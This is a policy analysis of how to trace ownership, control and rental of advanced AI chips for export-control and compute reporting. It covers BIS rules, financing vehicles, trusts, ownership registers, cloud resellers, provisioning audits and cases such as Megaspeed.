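For AI chips, BIS relies on the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence to send these chips to a company anywhere outside the US if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published in June, clarifies that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

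Accounts differ on whether the guidance closed a loophole. BIS says the requirement dates from November 2023 and never lapsed. But in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved it into a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the result as a potential loophole that stayed open for about a year. Some exporters may have believed they no longer needed a licence to supply, say, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The guidance lets bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they already have.

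Nobody has established how many chips Chinese companies bought this way, and NTD reports that the number is unclear. The only published figure, "hundreds of thousands", comes from one source who spoke to the South China Morning Post. It is also unclear whether that figure counts chips or servers, and a common type of AI server holds eight chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) uses it for chips in the headline and servers in the text.

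If the true figure were 200,000 Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, it would come to 500,000 H100e, about half of what Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A single anonymous source is not enough evidence to add that much to a country's total, but it is a good reason to ask sellers to name each customer's ultimate parent.

The California cases are different because the chips are sold inside the US. The May guidance applies only to destinations outside the country, and the Affiliates Rule, even when in force, does not cover US companies. So although an investigator can easily trace RiCloud AI to Shenzhen, neither rule would restrict Nvidia's sale to it.

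The records establish who owns RiCloud AI. The US government has accused neither the company nor Yuxing of wrongdoing. CBS News highlighted a $120 million agreement under which Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese firm known mostly as a whisky importer, would rent 300 of RiCloud AI's Nvidia servers. UKNIP cites a US securities filing that describes the agreement as a non-binding letter of intent that guarantees neither a final contract nor delivery. Those servers should not be counted in the importer's total or in China's.

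The sums at Aivres are much larger. Trade records analysed by the New York Times show that it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers containing Blackwell chips for two cloud businesses operating in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani. IBTimes UK reports that both supply AI cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, but cautions that the records do not establish any illegal transfer of chips to China. There is therefore good evidence of Chinese ownership at Aivres and of Chinese customers at the cloud businesses, but only suspicion that anyone broke the law in between.

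Nvidia's accounts show how much reported sales by country can depend on how a customer's location is defined. Nvidia used to report sales by the customer's billing address, and in November 2025 it switched to the customer's headquarters. The switch revealed another $7.9 billion of 2024 sales to companies with headquarters in China. But Nvidia still counts RiCloud AI as an American customer because its own office is in San Jose. Reporting by ultimate parent would count it as a Chinese customer. Nvidia also warns that the end customer and the delivery address may be outside the country of the headquarters.

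Two other BIS rules already require this extra step. A January rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users whose ultimate parent is in China or any of seven other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that applies the ultimate-parent test to data centre customers. Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester want the Commerce Department to tighten the rules for American subsidiaries as well.

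### What two financing vehicles own

Financing vehicles pose a different problem, because a company can depend entirely on a vehicle it owns no part of. Two of the best-documented examples own quite different things, though they look similar in news coverage.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it was financing Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, through a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. The venture's development budget of about $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but chips are not listed. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years with options to extend, and has promised a capped payment if it leaves within the first sixteen years and the campus is worth too little.

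Part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is financed through a vehicle that owns computing equipment and leases it to xAI. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was planning a financing of about $20 billion in which a special-purpose vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced a completed financing of this kind. Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, was acquiring $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo's funds led $3.5 billion of the financing. The lease is "triple net", so xAI pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on the equipment.

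The Hyperion venture holds a campus that can house an enormous number of chips, but it holds no chips. An investigator would need to look for those in Meta's own purchases and any separate chip leases. In xAI's case, the Valor fund holds title to the GB200s, so a search of xAI's assets would miss them. Journalists often add together figures like Hyperion's $27 billion, but counting that sum as Meta's compute would be wrong because it is measured in dollars and is for a campus without chips. A record of a financing vehicle therefore needs to state which assets the vehicle owns, with land, buildings, power equipment and chips listed separately.

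Epoch AI attributes all of Colossus 2 to xAI. This is reasonable for estimating who has compute, but it would be a poor basis for a legal filing because the Valor fund could truthfully report the same chips.

### When a vehicle returns to the balance sheet

Accounting rules sometimes force a company to consolidate a vehicle that it does not own. Under US rules, a company normally consolidates any business in which it holds most of the votes. But votes mean little in a vehicle that has hardly any equity and whose contracts settle the important decisions in advance. US accounting calls most vehicles of this kind variable interest entities, and a company has to consolidate one if it meets two conditions:

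- it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance;
- it bears losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant to the vehicle.

The international standard, IFRS 10, applies a similar test to every kind of company. An investor controls a company only if it has power over the company, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use that power to affect those returns.

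These tests are in large part a response to the collapse of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Earlier American practice let a sponsor leave a vehicle off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and had put in real equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Enron left a vehicle called Chewco off its balance sheet, but Chewco's outside equity turned out to be below 3%. A committee of Enron's own board concluded in 2002 that consolidating Chewco, together with the partnership it had invested in, added $628 million to Enron's reported debt for 2000.

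In 2003, American standard-setters replaced the 3% practice with a rule that a vehicle must be consolidated by whichever party would absorb most of its expected losses or receive most of its expected gains. Because this was still a calculation, a sponsor could avoid consolidating a vehicle by selling just enough of the expected losses to somebody else. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the standard-setters made the power to direct the vehicle the main test. That test is harder to avoid by adjusting the numbers, but it depends on judgement, and two competent auditors may disagree.

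The judgement matters for Hyperion. Meta is clearly exposed to the campus through its 20% stake and its guarantee. It also manages the construction and decides every few years whether to renew the lease. Yet Meta does not consolidate the venture, which implies that it does not think it holds the decisive powers. That may well be correct under the rule, but it means Meta's balance sheet does not show the full $27 billion campus, even though Meta is its only tenant.

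In *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era*, Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026), of the consulting firm Brattle, compare AI financing with the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They conclude that leaving a vehicle out of the accounts was not improper in itself, but that incomplete disclosure was, because it kept investors from seeing where the risk was and how much reported growth depended on affiliates. They also note that AI deals often link three or more parties, such as a chipmaker, a cloud company and a developer in which the chipmaker has invested, whereas the telecom deals of the dot-com years were mostly between two.

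A compute reporting rule that followed accounting consolidation would cover vehicles that a company controls in substance, which is an improvement on counting shares. It would still miss chips held by any vehicle structured to fail the power test. A company should therefore list every unconsolidated vehicle that supplies it with compute.

### Why trusts need their own fields

A trust can separate legal title, control and economic benefit, which usually go together in an ordinary company, because the trust deed may give someone other than the trustee or the beneficiary the power to instruct or replace the trustee. If a form has a single box for "owner", the person filling it in has to pick one of the three, and two people answering honestly could pick differently.

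Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is unusual because it exists to exercise control. The other kind of trust likely to appear in a compute total only holds an SPV's shares. Financiers often place these shares with a professional trustee, who holds them for a charity, so that neither the lender nor the company leasing the SPV's assets owns the SPV. Lawyers call such an SPV an orphan vehicle. The arrangement protects the assets if the lessee goes bankrupt.

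| Field | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | An orphan vehicle that leases out chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Trustees hold special shares in Anthropic | A trustee holds the vehicle's shares, and the vehicle owns the chips |
| Control | Trustees can elect directors | Contracts settle most decisions, and lenders can step in after a default |
| Economic benefit | The special shares carry no claim on profits | Lenders and investors receive the rent, and the charity gets what little is left |
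| Use of the compute | Anthropic | The developer that leases the chips |

All four ownership tests can fail to identify who controls an orphan vehicle. Its headquarters may be a service company's office in the Cayman Islands. Its ultimate parent on paper is the trustee, which may hold hundreds of unrelated vehicles. Software that adds up holdings by parent could therefore list the trustee as one of the world's largest owners of AI compute. Under the 50% test, the vehicle has a single, reputable owner with a 100% stake. Under the accounting control test, the controller may be the lessee, the financier or nobody.

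A report should record separately who holds title to the compute, who controls it, who benefits from it and who uses it. For a trust, it should also give the date of the trust deed and name anyone who can replace or instruct the trustee. It should mark a trust with an undisclosed beneficiary as an unresolved link, even if the trustee is a well-known bank.

### How well ownership registers have worked

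Much of this tracing would be unnecessary if governments kept accurate lists of who controls companies. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to report their "persons with significant control" to a free public register. These are people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or have significant influence in some other way, including through a trust. In the example with stakes of 30% and 25%, a register with this threshold would show the first owner but not the second, who has exactly 25%.

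The register's coverage is excellent, but for years nobody checked the entries. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 controllers listed as under two years old. More than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their controller, which the rules generally do not allow. Some 335,000 companies, around 8% of the total, declared that they had no controller. Many of these declarations may have been true, since a company with five equal owners has nobody above 25%, but someone who wanted to hide their control could easily have made the same declaration.

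Outsiders found these errors because the register was public and they could download all of it. Parliament gave the registrar, Companies House, stronger powers to query and reject filings, which took effect in March 2024. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors and controllers in November 2025, with a one-year transition for existing ones. The checks should stop infants from being registered as controllers, but they do much less to catch an adult who lends his name to someone else, because his passport is genuine.

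Trusts have been a particular weakness of ownership registers. Britain has a separate register for foreign companies that own British property. Advani and colleagues, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), found that the public could not learn the beneficial owners of 71% of the properties on it, mostly because the government chose to collect information about trusts without publishing it. If a compute register did the same, owners who wanted to stay hidden would presumably hold their compute through trusts.

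The European Union required its members to open similar registers to everyone until its Court of Justice struck down the requirement in November 2022. The court held that unrestricted public access interfered disproportionately with privacy and the protection of personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days, though authorities and banks kept their access. A 2024 directive requires members to give access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and researchers, by July 2026. The closures made it much harder for outsiders to run the kind of bulk analysis that exposed the British errors, so less is known about the quality of the European data.

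The US Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that would keep the data confidential and share it with law enforcement. FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file when reporting began in 2024. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, which was more than 99% of those expected to file. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report. The exemption makes the law much less useful for tracing AI chips, because a Chinese group that would have to report if it registered its existing Chinese company in California can avoid doing so by forming a new subsidiary there.

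The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company, fund or trust, is less ambitious and has held up better. It came out of the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to add up what Lehman Brothers' many subsidiaries owed banks. The foundation GLEIF oversees the system and publishes all its records for free. A code stays the same when a company changes its name, so if Inspur Systems had one, its connection to Aivres would have been easy to follow.

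Since 2017, LEI records have also included each entity's direct and ultimate parent, where it has them. The records use the accounting definition of a parent, so a vehicle that Meta does not consolidate would not show Meta as its parent. Most entities give a reason instead of naming a parent, for example that natural persons control them or that the information is not public. Many of these reasons are valid, but they leave the parent data far less complete than the basic data.

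LEIs also cover only a small fraction of the world's companies. About 3 million entities had one in 2025, mostly because financial regulators required it. A large minority of the codes have lapsed because the holder stopped paying for the annual renewal, and nobody has confirmed those records recently. GLEIF's published data-quality scores, which are above 99%, measure whether records follow the system's rules, so a false parent entered in the right format would pass.

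Requiring an LEI for every owner, operator and tenant in a compute report would be cheap and would almost completely settle the first of the six steps. Each LEI record also shows whether the issuer corroborated the information independently or relied only on what the entity reported. The British register had nothing comparable for most of its first decade.

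## Tracing rented compute through layers of cloud providers

A cloud provider with a clear ownership structure can still rent all its compute to companies that no ownership record links to it. The evidence of those rentals is in the provider's own files, and it becomes weaker each time someone resells the capacity.

### What the provider can see

Suppose developer Z rents 20,000 H100s from one provider. The provider has the contract, the account holder's name and the payer's details. It knows which chips it allocated to Z and for how many hours, because it bills for them. It built the network, so it also knows whether the chips form one tightly linked cluster, as a large training run needs, or a few thousand separate servers. Power draw and traffic between the machines give it a rough idea of how heavily the chips are being used.

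The provider doesn't normally know who Z's customers are or what the work is for. If Z's chatbot answers questions for a bank, the provider sees only that the chips are busy. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes similar limits on what providers can see. It argues that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell training from serving a model, and to measure how much compute a job used. The provider would need access to Z's code and data to check what data went into the training, or whether Z ran a particular safety test. The paper also lists evasion as an open problem, since a customer who knows how the provider classifies jobs can try to make training look like something else.

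A provider has less information about a "bare metal" rental, because the customer gets the whole machine and installs its own operating software. The provider may have only power readings and network counters.

### What each resale removes

Suppose a data-centre operator rents 8,000 chips to a large cloud company. The operator's invoices name only the cloud company, which adds the chips to a pool of 30,000 others and sells computing hours from the pool. One buyer is a reseller, which takes the equivalent of 5,000 chips and has 41 customers, including Z.

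Only the reseller has Z's name, and it may not know which building the chips are in. The operator knows the building and every serial number but doesn't know about Z. Pooling is the biggest obstacle to tracing. Once scheduling software has moved Z's jobs among 38,000 chips for three months, there may be no specific set of chips that Z rented. An auditor could still work out how many hours Z used, but only with records from both the cloud company and the reseller. If the reseller is in a country where the auditor has no authority, the auditor sees only the reseller's name and not the names of its 41 customers.

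A provider can also sell a model's output instead of the use of chips. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their scheme, which covers only providers whose customers have enough control over what the hardware does. This fits a use rule that stops tracing at whoever decides which software runs, but it gives a reseller a reason to call a cluster rental a "managed service". The scheme does include chips that a company supplies to its own AI laboratory, so Google would have to include DeepMind even if it never opened an account for it.

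### Making providers keep records

Heim and colleagues propose that the law treat cloud providers somewhat like banks and airlines, which already check identities and keep records on the state's behalf. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records of each customer's usage, verify who customers are and some of what they do, and cut off those who break the rules. Calculating a customer's total compute requires both usage records and identity checks, to establish how much compute each account used and who it belongs to.

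The scheme would apply only to customers working at the frontier of AI, which spares ordinary cloud users and keeps the number of files small. However, a customer could try to split its work among providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Heim and colleagues are more worried about customers moving to countries with looser rules, and consider adoption by many governments essential. They also accept that foreign governments may not want American companies keeping files on their agencies and firms.

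Verification can cover what rented compute is used for, but only to a limited extent. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, so that a small biology laboratory renting a huge cluster would attract questions. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because a front company can choose a line of business that needs a lot of compute.

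### A provisioning audit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audit uses four steps to measure the compute that each provider has supplied to each customer, and relies less on what customers declare.

1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and billing records for the period and links them to each customer's identifier, adding utilisation or power readings if it has them.
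2. It calculates the operations each job performed: peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the hours in the logs with the hours on the bill.
4. Twice a year, it reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

For example, Z has 20,000 H100s for a 90-day quarter. Each chip peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Z trains a model on all 20,000 for 60 days, then uses 15,000 to serve customers for the other 30.

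| Job | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,000 | 60 | 40% | 28.8 million | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving | 15,000 | 30 | 25% | 10.8 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Total in the logs | | | | 39.6 million | 10.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Total on the bill | 20,000 | 90 | | 43.2 million | |

The bill shows 3.6 million more chip-hours than the logs. This equals exactly 5,000 chips rented for 30 days, so Z probably paid for chips it left idle in the last month. But the logs could also be missing a job. At 40% utilisation, a job of that size would add another 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of the total, so the auditor should ask for the power readings.

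Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that cannot measure utilisation multiply billed hours by a default rate. Suppose a licence condition forbids supplying more than 10²⁶ operations to any one customer in a quarter. A default of 30% puts Z at 9.2 × 10²⁵, inside the limit, while 40% puts it at 1.2 × 10²⁶, over the limit. The rule also has to name the number format, because using the 16-bit peak would halve every figure. Billed chip-hours, listed by chip model, are much harder to dispute.

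Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, which they define as useful but open to evasion by a sophisticated party. The rating is their judgement, as nobody has tried the method in export control. One weakness is that the logs and the bill in the third step both come from the provider. Comparing them will catch mistakes, but a provider helping Z to hide could alter both. Z's own payment records would be a better check.

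### The same quarter at three providers

Now suppose Z rents the same number of chips from three providers, with the same mix of work at each. To limit the burden, the rule requires audits only for customers that use more than 20 million chip-hours a quarter.

| Provider | Name on the account | Chips | Billed chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Z | 8,000 | 17.3 million | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
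| Q | A subsidiary of Z | 7,000 | 15.1 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| R | A reseller | 5,000 | 10.8 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 10.1 × 10²⁵ |

No provider reaches the threshold, so none files a report, although Z has used more than twice the threshold in total. Lowering the threshold to 10 million hours would make all three providers report, but under three different names. Someone who knew that Q's customer belongs to Z could combine two of the reports, but the total would be 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, still under the limit. They could detect the breach only if the reseller also disclosed who used its 5,000 chips.

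Z may use several clouds without trying to hide anything. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives several ordinary reasons for doing so, including protection against outages, lower prices and not depending on a single supplier. Splitting one training run across clouds is harder because its chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer could easily train at P and serve its customers from Q and R.

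Avellar and Grunewald recognise the problem and suggest that cloud providers share information, as American banks can share signs of fraud. For decades, financial regulators have had to add up one customer's positions across competing firms, with very different results in two markets.

### How futures regulators add up one trader's accounts

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or oil, at a set price on a later date. A trader who holds enough contracts can distort the price, and can spread them over several brokers to avoid notice. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) therefore requires each broker to report, every business day, any account whose position in a commodity exceeds a set level. The broker also files a form naming the people who own and control the account, and the CFTC can require the trader to file another about its business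 and affiliates.

To apply its limits on position size, the CFTC then generally combines accounts if the same person controls the trading or owns 10% or more, with exemptions for owners who have no say in the trading. If Z held wheat contracts through P, Q and R, the CFTC could add up the three positions without any broker learning what Z held through the others.

A futures broker with an omnibus account is like a compute reseller. It trades through a second broker on behalf of many customers, whose names the second broker usually doesn't know. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires the first broker to report its own large customers, even if that broker is foreign. If a foreign broker or trader refuses to answer the CFTC's questions, the CFTC can order American brokers to accept only trades from it that reduce its existing positions. A compute regulator could similarly bar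 providers from selling new capacity to a reseller that won't name its large customers.

According to the CFTC, the positions it collects usually cover 70–90% of all open contracts in a market. It can calculate that share because the exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, has its own count of every open contract. Cloud computing has no clearing house, so a regulator adding up providers' reports would need another source for the total amount of compute to calculate what share the reports cover.

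Large-position reporting works only for the markets it covers. In August 2006, the New York Mercantile Exchange told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its large natural gas positions. Amaranth moved much of its trading to a largely unregulated electronic exchange, where the CFTC did not receive routine reports of large positions. Amaranth collapsed the following month, and in 2008 Congress extended the reporting rules to important contracts on such exchanges. An AI developer could similarly avoid reporting by moving from a cloud provider that has to report to one that doesn't.

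### Archegos and the banks that saw only their own share

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, bet on shares mostly through total return swaps. In these swaps, a bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss, so the client gains or loses as if it owned the share but doesn't appear on the company's shareholder register. The bank usually buys the shares itself to hedge the swap.

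Archegos had swaps with several banks, including Credit Suisse, Nomura, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, often on the same few companies. According to US prosecutors, its positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion in the year to March 2021. Each bank knew its own part of that total. When some of the stocks fell that month, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral, and they rushed to sell the same stocks. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

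The banks had asked Archegos about its positions elsewhere, but Archegos misled them, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Nobody else could correct Archegos's answers, because American regulators were not yet collecting reports on this kind of swap. Congress had ordered the reporting in 2010, but it did not begin until November 2021, eight months after the collapse.

Regulators can now combine data on a client's swap positions at different banks, but each bank still cannot see what the client holds elsewhere. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making the largest positions public in December 2021 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, issued guidelines under which banks should get better information from such clients and limit their exposure if they can't get it.

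For compute, this is a reason to send the records to one authority instead of relying on providers to share them. The American bank scheme that Avellar and Grunewald cite is voluntary. A provider earning hundreds of millions of dollars from Z has little reason to look for Z's other suppliers, and would be reluctant to show its customer list to competitors. The Archegos case is even stronger evidence against relying only on the total that Z reports.

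### Passing the duty down by contract

Even if no law requires it, a provider can use a contract term called a flow-down clause to make its resellers identify their customers. The reseller promises to check its customers' identities and owners, keep usage records, refuse certain buyers and let the provider inspect its files. It also promises to put the same clause in its own contracts, so that the next reseller has the same duties.

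In practice, the duty weakens at each step. The provider can normally enforce the promise only against its own customer, not against a company further down the chain that lies to its reseller. Foreign privacy or secrecy law may stop a reseller from handing over names. The provider also loses income if it finds a problem, because the usual remedy is to end the contract.

Two landlords of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026, show how landlords tend to respond once a government acts. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* reports that Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, after the US investigation had begun. American banks lending to Bridge's Malaysian business then tightened their loan terms. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the second landlord,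 DayOne, began telling its lenders on 24 November, just after the blacklisting, that it would end its dealings with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, within 90 days. In both cases the contract let the landlord end the arrangement after a government had acted, but there is no sign that it gave anyone an early warning.

### The American customer-identification rule that never arrived

The Commerce Department tried to put the flow-down duty into law. In January 2021, President Trump ordered it to write customer identification rules for American cloud infrastructure providers because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 and took comments until 29 April.

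The proposal would have required each provider to run a written customer-identification programme. Providers would have had to find out whether each account had a foreign customer or beneficial owner and, if so, collect and verify names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed their own programmes. An American provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix its programme would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This requirement would have been much stronger than a private contract clause, because a provider that kept such a reseller past the deadline would itself have broken the law.

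Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, stayed in place. But the department does not appear to have issued a final rule on the checks, and in September 2025 Ramzanali was still recommending that Congress legislate for them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power over remote use of advanced chips, was before Congress in July 2026.

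Even a final rule would have missed much of the business that now worries US officials. The proposal covered only American providers and companies reselling their services, so it would not have applied to a Singaporean company that buys its own chips and rents them out from Malaysia. BIS took a different approach in November 2026, with export rules that reach such companies through the chips they buy.

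### How much China rents from South-East Asia

Chinese developers clearly rent advanced chips abroad, but estimates of how many vary widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. It thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, though there is much less information about this. It also thinks they prefer other countries because American agencies can investigate more easily on US soil.

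The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's total AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia. Because the total includes the rented chips, a quarter means one rented chip for every three owned, and a third means one for every two. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they still owned only that much, a quarter would mean about 330,000 H100e of rented capacity. Their stock has presumably grown since, so the figure would be higher.

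King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be adding more than 60% to China's own. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of China's total, more than IFP expects at the end of 2027. The two estimates measure different things, since King's is how much China would gain if it rented a given share of a very large market. Cloud providers have the records needed to count the chips China rents, but nobody has collected them, so both figures are estimates rather than counts.

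Claims about which chips were used for particular models also don't establish how the developers got them. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his own research found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones, and only rented chips belong in an estimate of remote access.

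### What is known about Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case depends on the same distinction. The company may have rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, which American rules mostly allowed until November 2026, or it may have sent chips to China, which would have broken those rules. News coverage often treats the two as the same.

Much of the business arrangement is undisputed. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and installs them in rented data centres (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, according to Bloomberg's sources. If that figure refers to IT power, it could run about 12,000 H100s, or enough B200s to provide about 22,000 H100 equivalents. DayOne would know how much power it leased out, but only Speedmatrix would have the names of the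 customers using the chips.

The Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department, reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June, and BIS agents later inspected a site with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Newsio reports that Singapore's police told CNBC they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law.

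The diversion of chips to China remains an allegation. Tom's Hardware traces it to a 2025 New York Times investigation, which found that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and alleged that it either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2025) relies on press reports to treat the diversion as fact and to call Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. BIS has since given the 7Road link some support by naming "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies in its blacklisting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred.

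The most useful allegation for anyone counting compute is that Megaspeed imported far more chips than its usage data could account for. The claim is thinly sourced, since it comes from the headline of an article on Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator, but comparing imports with usage is the right check. Chips that Megaspeed imported and did not run should be in storage, at another site or out of the country. Malaysia may be able to narrow this down. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*, companies have needed a permit since July 2025 to re-export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia, and the ministry never gave Speedmatrix one. The ministry is now checking with customs whether any of the chips left the country.

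It is also unclear how well Nvidia's "no sell" decision worked. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the decision, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Without that permission, the shipments would look like a simple failure to match a subsidiary to its parent.

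Until investigators publish more, a careful analyst compiling an export-control total would list Megaspeed's capacity separately, as compute that Chinese companies may be using. No one could complete a treaty total based on territory until they established which country the chips are in.

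## Filing and judging reports under present law

The American rule that covers companies like Megaspeed took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that provide a lot of compute to Chinese companies. It is an interim final rule, so BIS could still change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in the rule.

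This rule doesn't require anyone to report a company's total compute, but it does require records that each cover part of a total. Sellers must collect information about data centres' customers, shippers must report some deliveries every month, and anyone who relies on the rule's exemption for recommender systems must submit a filing.

### When a sale needs a licence

The main control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. According to two summaries in National Law Review (both 2026), a server maker that wanted to sell 64 H100s to a data centre in Japan, for example, would have to answer five questions.

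1. Is the product covered? The control applies to advanced AI chips, servers and other products that contain them, and the related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
2. Is the data centre outside the United States? Any foreign country counts, including close allies.
3. Does the data centre serve restricted customers? These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
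4. How much compute do those customers get? The threshold is access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, now or in the future.
5. Does the seller know? In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. BIS can also tell a seller directly that a particular sale needs a licence.

The fourth question is about the customers' access, so if the Japanese data centre already gives a Chinese company access to 2,000 H100s, the sale of 64 more needs a licence, even though 64 H100s come to only about 1 million TPP. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS says otherwise, and BIS decides applications case by case. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, applications for chips of this kind had to include a purchase order even before the rule, so the licence file should at least show a buyer and a quantity.

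The control continues after delivery. If the data centre later passes the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get BIS's authorisation. The seller must warn the buyer of this at the time of sale.

Data centres that were already over the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to carry on. On the rule's wording, applying by then is not enough, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS acts. The consequence named in the rule is "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that has to keep buying new chips.

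### Linked sites and resellers

The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and a digital link is enough. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's compute over several buildings. If a Chinese company has 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, each site provides 6.3 million TPP. Together they provide 12.7 million, which needs a licence if the sites are linked.

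The answer is much less clear if two unrelated operators own the sites. The sites arguably share a workload if the customer connects them itself and runs one job across both. But neither operator would necessarily know about the other, and each would report 400 chips to a seller that asked.

Access through an intermediary counts too. If the Johor operator rents its chips to a Singaporean reseller, and the reseller's biggest customer is a Chinese developer renting 800 H100s, the operator is indirectly providing 12.7 million TPP to a restricted customer. But the operator's records list only the reseller.

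### The duty to know the customer's customers

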